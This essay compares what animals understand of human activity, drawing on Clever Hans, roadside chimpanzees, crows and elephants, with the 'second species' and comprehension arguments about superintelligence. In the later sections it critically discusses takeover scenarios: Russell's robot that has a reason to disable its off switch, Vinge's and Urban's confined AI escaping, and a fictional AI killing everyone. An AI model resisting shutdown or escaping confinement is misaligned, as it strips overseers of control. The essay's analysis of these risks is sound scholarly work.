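# What Animals Understand of Human Activity, and What This Suggests About Humans and Superintelligence

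## The question and how it can be studied

A chimpanzee in a city zoo can come to know the building next to its enclosure and the people who walk in and out of it. Could it also learn that people made the building? The building was there before the chimpanzee arrived, and no keeper has ever laid bricks in front of it, so the chimpanzee would have to connect the people to the building through a process it has never seen.

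These questions belong to comparative cognition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* defines as the study of cognition across the tree of life. Research on how animals understand humans is now its own field. In *Humans in an Animal's World*, Nawroth, Baciadonna and Emery (2021) introduce 18 articles on the subject, which cover dogs, cows, ravens, elephants and other animals. They remark that research on dogs used to focus mainly on what people understand about dogs.

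A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every cognitive task. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence claim that it would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals, and two conclusions are drawn from this species analogy. The power argument is that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence, as the fate of other species depends on humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that intelligence made humans powerful and that chimps do not control the planet. The comprehension argument is that humans could not understand what a superintelligence does, as other species cannot understand what humans do. The usual example is a skyscraper. Tim Urban wrote in a 2015 essay on his blog Wait But Why that a chimp can recognize a skyscraper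 but can never understand that humans built it.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Urban told an audience that humans are the chimps' "complete masters" and that humans might not even understand what a superintelligence had done. This combines an argument about power with one about comprehension. The two are separate, since a gorilla that understood logging perfectly would still lose its forest. The comprehension argument also rests on a factual premise about animals, which Urban treats as obvious but which needs checking.

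### Four levels of understanding

The claim that "animals cannot understand what humans do" is too general to check. An animal may understand at least four things about a human activity: its signs and regularities, the purposes of the people involved, its hidden causes, and the distant or collective process behind it. A road through a forest, for example, involves all four.

At Bulindi, in western Uganda, about twenty wild chimpanzees live in scraps of forest and farmland on either side of a busy two-lane road, which they have to cross to reach food. *Running the Risk* (Tellier, Druelle and colleagues, 2025) analysed film of 129 crossings. The signs of a road include engine noise and the speed and direction of cars, and the chimpanzees clearly respond to some of them. Of the 1,143 cautious acts filmed, 1,103 were checks for traffic, and the animals were more likely to hurry when more vehicles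 were passing. But they did not pick quiet hours to cross. Nearly a third of the filmed crossings were between five and seven in the evening, when traffic was, if anything, heavier.

Where the chimpanzees crossed doesn't show that they know where cars go slowly. Eighty of the crossings took place on a 200-metre stretch between two speed humps, although the rest of the study road was nearly four times as long. But that stretch also had the thickest roadside cover, and the authorities had put the humps where chimpanzees often crossed, so slower traffic may not be why they crossed there.

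Recognising what people do is different from understanding their purposes. One driver is late for work, and another has slowed down to look at the apes. At Bulindi, field assistants sometimes signalled to drivers to slow down so that the chimpanzees could cross safely. A chimpanzee could learn that an assistant standing on the tarmac is a sign that cars will stop. To understand that he wants the animals to get across, and would therefore walk down the road if they moved, it would need some theory of mind, the ability to attribute perceptions, goals, knowledge or beliefs to others.

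Another question is whether an animal understands what makes a vehicle move. An animal that has only ever linked danger with engine noise should see no threat in a truck rolling silently downhill with its engine off, while one with some idea that weight and slope can also move a truck would get out of the way. Plenty of drivers know very little about how their vehicles work, but people do at least look for such causes without needing a reward. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* gives the example that many people are curious about how automobiles work even when their own car starts.

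Watching traffic, for however long, would not reveal why the road is there. The authorities widened and tarmacked it in 2018, partly because of oil development in the region. The full explanation involves ministries, contracts and a world market for oil, and probably nobody driving on the road could give all of it. The zoo chimpanzee's building raises the same difficulty. One hidden cause of the building is that people made it. A city's reasons for wanting it, and the way hundreds of strangers came to work on it together, belong to a collective process that ended before the chimpanzee was born.

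These levels classify what can be known about an activity and do not rank species. The same animal might understand people's purposes at feeding time but judge traffic only by its noise and speed.

### Associative learning and causal understanding

Much of the dispute about animal minds is over whether animals learn by association or understand causes, which is often hard to tell from their behaviour. Associative learning is learning that one event predicts another, without any idea of what connects them. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* counts knowledge as associative if it can come merely from the statistical relations between cues and outcomes. Causal understanding is representing what produces an event, so that one can predict the result of a change never seen before.

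Sawa and Kurihara (2014), in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, explain the difference with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle, and low air pressure also brings rain. The needle has no effect on the rain. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days and on 80% of the days when the needle is low. Somebody who has only learned the association will expect rain at 80% on seeing a low needle, and so will somebody who understands the pressure. Now push the needle down by hand. The association still gives 80%. Causal understanding gives 30%, because the hand has cut the link between pressure and needle, and the needle's position no longer carries any news about the weather. In symbols:

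P(rain | needle seen low) = 0.8, but P(rain | needle pushed low) = P(rain) = 0.3.

Statisticians represent an intervention, such as moving a barometer's needle by hand, as "graph surgery". They draw arrows from air pressure to the needle and from air pressure to rain, delete the arrow into whatever was set by hand, and forecast from what remains. If nobody touches the barometer, someone who knows only that the needle predicts rain will make the same forecasts, and carry an umbrella on the same days, as someone who knows that air pressure causes both. According to Sawa and Kurihara, whether rats can reason about interventions like this is still debated.

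The classic animal case is Tony, a fox terrier whose owner, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, described him in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he put his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifted it and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan had seen the habit form and thought Tony had learned it by chance and repetition. Tony used to push his head out between the railings, happened one day to do it under the latch, and with practice got better at going straight to the right spot. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015), Morgan wrote that an onlooker might well imagine a train of thought instead, beginning with why the gate stays shut and going on to the latch that holds it.

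Morgan's story is plausible, but how Tony learned to open the gate does not quite settle what he ended up knowing. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects to treating any sign of learning from experience as proof that understanding is absent, since understanding might come from experience, and children have to learn about latches too. To find out what Tony understood, one would have to change the gate, perhaps by fitting a latch that opens downwards or by replacing the latch with string. A dog that knew what the latch was for would stop making the lifting movement once the latch was gone.

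Wild animals seldom face such a test by chance. *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* (Goumas, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also points out that associations are good enough for most of their dealings with people. An animal that relies on associations may therefore live its whole life without anyone noticing a gap in its understanding. *What animals do not do or fail to find* cites the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's view that people can almost never tell what kind of process produces a behaviour without an experiment.

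### Clever Hans

The best-known example of what an experiment can add is the case of Hans, a horse who lived in a Berlin courtyard and in 1904 was answering arithmetic questions by tapping a forefoot. His owner, von Osten, believed in the horse's abilities, and some leading experts on animal behaviour at first agreed. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911, describes how his experiments disproved their view.

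Pfungst alternated between trials in which the questioner knew the answer and trials in which nobody present did, so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or upset horse. When the task was to tap the numeral on a card, Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the numeral and 8% of the 49 in which he did not. In one run, Hans tapped fourteen times for an 8 when von Osten did not know what the card showed, and eight times when he did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31.

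The trials without knowledge are a control condition, a version of the test that removes one thing the animal might be relying on and keeps everything else the same. If the animal still succeeds, it did not need that thing. Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, so his earlier successes had not come from arithmetic.

To find out where they had come from, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Smaller blinders had let him peep round the edge, and von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, about half the "blind" answers in one series were right, which might have suggested that Hans did not need to see anybody.

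The horse was watching for tiny movements that questioners didn't know they were making. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could produce wrong answers at will. For example, he asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen.

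Hans the horse had found a regularity in human behaviour that people watching Pfungst never noticed, however closely they looked, unless they already knew about it. He was better than the humans at detecting the signs of a human activity, but nothing in the results suggests that he understood what the activity was about.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many papers on animal cognition are still published without proper controls for cueing. He mentions a study of scent dogs by Lit and colleagues, in which handlers reported more alerts at spots they wrongly believed held the target scent. In his own first job in the field, he handed treats to chimpanzees as they matched numerals to dots on a computer, and his first instruction was never to look at the screen while they worked.

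### Crediting animals with too much or too little

Hans is the standard warning against crediting animals with too much understanding. Morgan had already proposed a rule against this, now known as Morgan's canon, which says that psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it. He later added, in a passage quoted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, that the higher explanation is allowed if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. In a survey reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of researchers agreed that the canon is important, though many of those who commented warned against applying it blindly.

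According to *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, the opposite error had no name for a long time, until the primatologist Frans de Waal called it "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits that animals have. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example of crediting animals with too little. To test whether dogs understand that a hidden object continues to exist, psychologists put a reward in a small container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at finding the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. It later emerged that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

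I doubt that a general rule can protect anyone from both errors at once.

Beckers et al., introducing a set of papers on whether animals merely associate or also infer, say that the debate has made remarkably little progress and that Morgan's canon will not fix this. They want researchers to work out carefully how the rival accounts differ. In the species analogy, crediting chimpanzees with too little understanding makes the gap between them and people look wider, and the comprehension argument look stronger, than it is. Crediting them with too much has the opposite effect.

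Even a well-controlled test usually involves very few animals. The 2025 review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* found a median of seven subjects in studies of great apes, as did an earlier review of 574 papers on primate cognition. Results from so few animals at one site can be badly misleading. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021) discusses a task in which an animal must reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at it through the wall. Squirrel monkeys had a median score of 5% in Kyoto and 60% in St Andrews, and no monkey in Kyoto beat the St Andrews median. If the two groups had belonged to different species, someone would probably have reported a species difference. In the paper's simulations, some comparisons between groups had a false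 positive rate closer to 50% than to the conventional 5%.

Most of the animals are captive, too. Of the 1,119 articles that *Primate cognition in zoos* reviews, 27% came from field sites and nearly all the rest from research centres, zoos and sanctuaries. Captivity matters especially in studies of what animals know about people because, as Goumas and colleagues warn, long experience of humans is likely to change how an animal behaves. A laboratory chimpanzee, which has spent its life among doors, keys and keepers, may know much more about people than a wild chimpanzee at Bulindi does, but nothing about roads.

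Small captive samples are therefore much better evidence that an ability exists than that it is absent. If the experiment is well controlled, a single ape can show that a feat is possible for a chimpanzee. But if seven apes fail to learn who made the building, another chimpanzee might still learn it with a different upbringing or a better test. To conclude that no chimpanzee could, researchers would need failures at many sites and with several methods, in tests that an animal with the ability would have passed.

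## The argument from other species to superintelligence

### From Butler's horses to Bostrom's gorillas

The species analogy goes back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, that machines were evolving. They had developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, far faster than animals or plants change, with human use playing the role of natural selection. Engineers were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would serve machines as intellect has served humans. He expected that people would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

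Butler expected people to fare rather well under machines. Owners look after their horses because they need them, and machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which he could hardly imagine. Yet in his last paragraph he called for a war to the death against every machine. The letter is at least half a joke (a footnote presents the bump under a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ), so it is hard to tell whether he meant the prediction or the call to war. But his point about dependence is serious, and later writers lost it when they compared people to wild animals that nobody needs instead of to horses.

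I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would design still better machines. It would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good but argues that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". However, rabbits never tried to design humans to serve them, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens when people try to design a machine that serves them. Vinge partly conceded this. He thought that nobody could prevent or confine superhuman machines, but that people, as "the initiators", were free to set the starting conditions.

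Vinge also made a version of the comprehension argument. He distinguished a human-like mind that runs very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, from a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog that thought for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. He expected the better kind of mind to shape the future, and wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall" when they tried to imagine that future. He admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two after such machines arrived.

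The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would similarly come to depend on a machine superintelligence. A gorilla in a well-guarded national park depends on humans just as much as one in a logging concession does, so the comparison alone doesn't establish whether things would go badly for us. Bostrom immediately added that humans have one advantage, which is making the first move.

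Bostrom's opening chapter gives a longer account of how brains led to power. Fairly small changes in the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, and these abilities led to better technology. As populations grew, especially after people adopted agriculture, they had more ideas, and those ideas spread faster. On this account, a cleverer brain was only the start of a long process, much of which depended on people exchanging ideas.

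Bostrom's book also contains a fable, which Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) summarizes. Some sparrows decide to adopt a baby owl so that it will help and protect them when it grows up, and they ignore the few who doubt that this is a good idea. The danger comes from the choice of an owl, which is a predator. The story would have no point if the sparrows adopted a swan, even though a swan would also grow up to be far stronger than they are.

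### The chimpanzee and the skyscraper

Tim Urban wrote about the chimpanzee and the skyscraper in his essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) judged that Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil nearly a decade earlier.

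Like Vinge, Urban starts from the difference between speed and quality. He wrote that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't work out in ten years how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person could do in a few hours. The chimpanzee can't even grasp that such abilities exist. Urban says it fails to understand the skyscraper because it takes anything that huge to be part of nature.

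Urban extended the comparison with chimpanzees to AI by drawing a staircase with animals on the lower steps, humans above them and empty steps above the humans. A machine two steps above humans, he argued, would exceed people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees, and people could never understand what it can do, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top would be to people as people are to ants. Urban concluded that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence will do or how it will affect humanity.

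Urban cites no experiment for his claims about the chimpanzee, and his source notes and reading list, which cover AI, forecasting and the human mind, include no study of apes. He admits in a footnote that he placed the animals on the staircase roughly, without numerical data. This is forgivable because Wait But Why is a popular blog and he was trying to convey an idea, but many readers will have taken the claim for an established finding. He may still be right, but "never" is a very strong word to use about what an animal can learn, and he applies it to every chimpanzee, whatever its upbringing.

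The example is also ambiguous. In the essay, the chimpanzee can't realise that anyone built the skyscraper. In Urban's talk, as Knowledge at Wharton reported it, he asked the audience to imagine explaining to a chimpanzee how one was built. If people could not understand how a superintelligence had made something, they would be roughly where most city dwellers already are with skyscrapers. They would be much worse off if they could not even recognise that anything had been made, and only this second failure matches the chimpanzee in the essay.

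### The gorilla problem and the second species

Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), before he had named the "gorilla problem", that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now be wishing that they hadn't. He then explained, without referring to gorillas, that the specific danger of advanced AI is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. For example, a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has turned it off.

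In 2019 Russell used chimpanzees to answer an objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees either. He wrote that this would be little comfort to animals that survive "only because we deign to allow it". This is a good reply to Kelly because it shows that one species can hold power over another without being better at everything, but it doesn't show which abilities the power comes from.

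The "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Russell in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, pointed out that humans, unlike gorillas, get to design the more intelligent "species" themselves. He added that they should have good arguments that their design will work before they go ahead.

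Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the same worry the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he wrote that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs became better at those tasks and did not want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo found this argument plausible but vague, and replaced it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with what people want; and they will gain control of humanity's future. He expected these claims to have a significant chance of coming true unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

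Ngo was most confident that people would build such AIs, and least confident that the AIs would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. *AGI safety from first principles* emphasizes goals partly because Ngo thinks humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. A species with human brains but no interest in timber or farmland would not have cleared the gorillas' forest.

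### The power argument

These writers differ over which animals to use and how much they claim. The power argument that most of them share has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans largely control what happens to other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent, and not because they are stronger.
3. People may build AI that is much more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would give this AI the same kind of control over humans.
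5. Therefore, humanity's fate would depend on what the AI did.

Human dependence on a superintelligence would lead to disaster only if the AI's goals conflicted with human interests. The comparison with gorillas can't establish that they would, so Russell and Ngo both argue for this separately.

Joseph Carlsmith, who shares the worry, examines the argument carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In his version, chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, if given the choice, so humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", and gives several reasons for this assessment.

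Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits. It is debatable whether "intelligence" best explains that control, even if the term includes intelligence used within a culture and with inherited technology. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

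He uses "intelligence" broadly, for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and cooperating. Including cooperation makes it easier to believe that intelligence gave humans their power. But an AI would then also need to be good at cooperating, or have some substitute for it, before anyone could expect it to gain power the way humans did.

The caveat Carlsmith considers more important is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

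The remaining argument hardly depends on other species. Humans have transformed the Earth in pursuit of their aims, which shows how powerful intelligent agents can be. If people add much more of this power to the world through nonhuman agents, Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to expect dramatic effects and to wonder how well anyone will control them.

Carlsmith returned to the analogy in 2024, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, and reduced it to the premise that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He assumes the AIs' greater power without arguing for it. He knows this, and calls the argument an "intuition pump", meaning an example that prompts a judgement without proving it. In a footnote, he says that if he had time for another sentence, he would add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent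 AIs whose goals turn out to conflict with human interests.

Short popular versions usually leave out such qualifications. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) asks in only a few lines whether humans might one day be in the chimps' position, although it attributes human power to learning and coordination as well as intelligence.

### The comprehension argument

Urban's essay provides most of the comprehension argument, which has a similar form:

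1. Other species cannot understand much of what humans do, however long they watch.
2. The reason is that human minds are better in kind, and not just faster or better informed.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
4. A gap of that size has the same effect wherever on the scale it falls.
5. Therefore, humans could not understand much of what a superintelligence does, even if it tried to explain.

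Researchers can test the first premise and at least part of the second, since an animal might fail to understand a building site only because it has never seen one.

The premise about gaps of equal size is much harder to test, and the staircase makes it look more obvious than it is because steps in a drawing are all the same height. Nobody has a unit for measuring the distance from chimpanzee to human and marking off the same distance above humans. Even with such a unit, the second gap might not have the same effect as the first. Understanding may be like climbing, where a person who can't climb a two-metre wall can't climb a four-metre one either, or like reading, where someone who has learned to read can read a long book as well as a short one. This is disputed, and evidence from chimpanzees can't settle it because it all comes from below the human level.

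### How the two arguments are related

The power argument does not depend on the comprehension argument, since gorillas that understood logging would still lose their forest. They could move away a little earlier if they knew when the crews would arrive, but they would have no money, lawyers or rifles to stop the logging.

In an example without animals, Russell writes that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligence than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. Someone who loses to AlphaGo may know all the rules, and may even see afterwards why each of the program's moves was good. Vinge's argument against confining a superhuman machine works in the same way. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a way out.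 The masters could have the same kind of mind as the prisoner and be able to understand the whole escape plan, but they would be too slow to stop it.

An animal that doesn't understand humans isn't necessarily harmed by them. Carlsmith describes the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wild octopus rides on his hand. The octopus presumably didn't know what a filmmaker was or why Foster kept coming back, but he treated her gently. Likewise, Butler's horse is well kept but doesn't know why its owner feeds it.

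The two arguments overlap in one place, where Urban uses incomprehension to explain why people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He compares them to a spider that plans to starve a human by refusing to share its web, because it can't conceive of someone picking an apple. Guards can't block an exit they haven't thought of, but a prisoner can escape through one they merely overlooked, as human prisoners sometimes do. So this part of the power argument requires only that people overlook something, not that they be incapable of understanding it.

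Taken literally, the comprehension argument works against the fear that usually comes with it. Urban wrote that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do, then concluded that almost any AI would be unfriendly unless its designers coded it carefully. He illustrated this with Turry, a fictional AI that kills everyone so that it can keep writing notes by hand. He reached his conclusion by reasoning about goals and what follows from them. If that reasoning is sound, people can understand something important about a superintelligence before it exists, and if they can't, they have no grounds for expecting disaster or any other outcome.

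### What an analogy can establish

An argument by analogy applies a conclusion about a familiar case to a new one because the two share a feature. It is strongest when that feature caused the result in the familiar case and nothing in the new case would prevent the same result.

Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, even though gorillas are physically stronger. This one example is enough to show that superior strength does not guarantee safety.

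To estimate a probability, someone would have to collect cases in which one species met a more intelligent one and count how often the more intelligent species took control. The result would depend on which pairs they included, since humans took control over gorillas but chimpanzees, in Carlsmith's example, did not take control over mice. The thousands of species whose fate humans now influence are closer to one observation than to thousands, because the same species wins every time, possibly for the same reasons. In none of these cases did the less intelligent species design the more intelligent one.

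An analogy can still be a good reason for caution, because it can make sense to prepare for a disaster without thinking it likely. *AGI safety from first principles* separates how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, and borrows an illustration from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but it would still make sense to put a lot of work into getting ready. But Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. At some point, then, the case for caution needs a rough probability, which the comparisons with aliens and gorillas can't provide.

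Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He reached the original figure by assigning rough probabilities to six premises, none of which refers to another species. They cover matters such as the incentives to build capable AI agents and the difficulty of giving them safe objectives.

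## How animals recognise people and learn to avoid or exploit them

Animals understand the signs and regularities of human activity better than any other part of it. A wild animal that meets people picks up a sight, sound or smell, sorts it into a category such as "people who hunt", and links that category with what usually follows. Sometimes it learns the link from other animals instead of from its own experience. It then decides whether to run, hide, attack or carry on feeding. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and field experiments can test some of them separately.

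### Telling people apart

Around Amboseli National Park in Kenya, Maasai herders come into conflict with elephants over water and grazing, and Maasai men sometimes spear one. Kamba men, who mostly farm, pose much less danger inside the park, and Maasai women take no part in the spearings. In *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues*, McComb, Shannon and colleagues (2014) tested whether elephants can tell these groups apart by voice. They recorded 35 people calling out in their own languages that elephants were approaching. They then hid a loudspeaker behind palm leaves, 50 metres from a family of elephants, and moved their vehicle away before playing a recording. They made 142 playbacks to 47 families.

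The elephants were more likely to sniff for the speaker, and to bunch together defensively, after hearing a Maasai man than after hearing a Kamba man. The paper's coefficients imply that the odds of sniffing were about 6.5 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20. The odds of bunching were about three times as high, but the interval ran from 1 to 9, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. Families also retreated more often from Maasai men than from Maasai women or boys.

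Which cue the elephants used is less clear. People tell men's voices from women's largely by pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, so McComb and colleagues altered both in ten recordings, giving men's voices the values of women's and vice versa. The elephants still reacted more strongly to the recordings made by men. They had not mistaken the altered men for boys, since real boys' voices alarmed them less than men's did. They may have been listening to breathiness or the melody of the sentence. The elephants had noticed a difference between men's and women's voices other than the ones people mainly rely on, much as Hans the horse had noticed head movements that nobody else saw.

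Sorting people into groups doesn't help an animal avoid a dangerous person who looks like everybody else. In 2006, University of Washington researchers wearing caveman masks trapped seven crows on campus, banded them and released them within minutes. A few days later, the biologist John Marzluff walked across campus in the same mask. In *How Crows Recognize Individual Humans, Warn Others*, Marzluff and Angell report that three of the 31 crows he met scolded him, giving the harsh calls and tail flicks that crows direct at predators. No crow had scolded the control mask, a likeness of Dick Cheney, on an earlier walk.

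*Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows* (Marzluff, Walls and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which researchers trapped 7 to 15 crows at each of five sites near Seattle, wearing a different mask at each site. Crows scolded and mobbed a mask more at the site where the trapper had worn it than at sites where it was one of the neutral masks, so their reaction did not depend on how ugly the face was. They reacted the same way to wearers of different sizes, ages and walking styles. When two masked people approached a crow and then walked off in different directions, the crow typically followed the one wearing the trapper's mask. The crows still recognised the faces at least 2.7 years after the trapping.

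Crows may not see faces as people do. People have particular trouble recognising upside-down faces, which suggests that they normally take in a face as a whole. In *Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans*, crows had no such trouble with human faces and may have been using single features, such as the shape of the eyes. Goumas and colleagues also mention that crows mobbed a person wearing a hat previously paired with the dangerous mask, even without the mask. The same review cites an experiment in which honeybees learned to pick out a photograph of one human face from others, so recognising a face cannot require much understanding of the person it belongs to.

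### Fearing everybody, or nobody

Recognition is only useful once an animal has linked what it recognises with an outcome, and sometimes one experience is enough to form that link. The campus crows learned from a few minutes in a net. *Wild American crows use funerals to learn about danger* (Swift, 2015) found that crows would scold a person for up to six weeks after seeing that person once with a dead crow. They did this even though a crow can't know from such a sight whether the person killed the dead crow or picked it up off the road.

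Many mammals seem to associate people in general with danger. For *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (2023), Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues set up cameras with loudspeakers at waterholes in the Greater Kruger National Park. When an animal came within about ten metres, the speakers played people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or birdsong as a control. Over 4,238 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from the human voices as from the lion sounds, and they left the waterhole in 40% less time. Of the 19 species, 18 either ran more often from the human voices or left faster. Similar experiments elsewhere compared human voices with the sounds of leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves. According to *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer*, animals in those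 experiments were a median of 2.1 times as likely to flee from the human voices as from the other sounds.

The human voices also frightened the Kruger animals more than gunshots did. Zanette and colleagues take this to mean that wildlife recognise people as the real danger and treat dogs and guns as lesser signs of it. That may be right, but they played every sound at the same volume, about as loud as conversation. At that volume, a gunshot would normally be far away and a voice close by. An animal that doesn't know what causes gunshots might still have learned to run from the nearer sound.

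Running from every human voice wastes a lot of drinking time in a park where many of the people are tourists. It may still be sensible because, as Goumas and colleagues point out, an animal loses far more by ignoring a hunter than by missing a meal, even if hunters are rare. The elephants of Amboseli save some of that time with a more selective rule that lets them keep feeding when Maasai women walk past.

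Animals also respond in different ways to different dangers. When McComb's team played lion roars to elephants in earlier work, the elephants often advanced in a mob, and they called out loud in 67% of cases. After human voices they called in 10% of cases, and they approached once in 32 playbacks of Maasai men. Mobbing can drive off a lion, but it would bring an elephant within reach of a spear. Diana monkeys, which Goumas and colleagues also discuss, normally approach a predator and give alarm calls. Poachers exploit this by imitating the calls of predators and of distressed prey. In areas with poaching, the monkeys have become better at telling imitations from real calls, and they call less.

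Island animals are the main exception. They generally let people come closer than related mainland species do, especially on more remote islands. A Galápagos marine iguana's heart beats faster when it sees a native bird of prey, but researchers found no such reaction to an approaching human, even in iguanas that people had caught before. Iguanas that a person had chased for some time showed no rise in stress hormones. Even after an unpleasant encounter with people, the iguanas don't seem to develop a fear of them. The dodo is the best-known victim of such tameness, and most of the bird and mammal species that have died out in recent history lived on islands.

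A lack of history with people doesn't always have this effect. On King George Island in the Antarctic, which people settled only recently, researchers repeatedly walked up to the nests of skuas, which are large predatory seabirds. On the fourth visit, the intruder came with a stranger in identical clothes, and the two walked off in opposite directions. All seven pairs of skuas went after the intruder. Skuas already defend their nests against other animals and probably tell individual skuas apart, so they may only have had to apply these abilities to people. Iguanas that had never had a large predator on land had far fewer such abilities to apply.

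### Learning from others

Many of the crows that scolded the caveman mask had never been trapped. *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows* (Cornell, Marzluff and Pecoraro, 2012) identifies several ways they could have learned about it. Some untrapped crows scolded the mask straight after the trapping, probably because they had joined the mob around the captured birds. Others scolded it later while alone, which suggests that they had learned from their neighbours in the meantime. Young crows whose parents had scolded the mask in front of them later scolded it on their own. At one site, scolding doubled in frequency over five years and spread at least 1.2 kilometres from where the crows were trapped.

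Crows that had been trapped themselves distinguished dangerous masks from neutral ones more precisely than crows that had learned from others. This seems unsurprising, since a crow learning from others sees only that they are angry at a person and has to guess which of the person's features matter.

Lee, Régli and colleagues (2019), in *Social learning about dangerous people by wild jackdaws*, showed experimentally that jackdaws can learn second-hand to fear a person. They presented nesting jackdaws with an unfamiliar person while playing jackdaw alarm calls. When the person returned, these birds showed more fear than a control group did. The person had done nothing to any jackdaw, so the birds had learned this fear from what sounded like other jackdaws' alarm calls.

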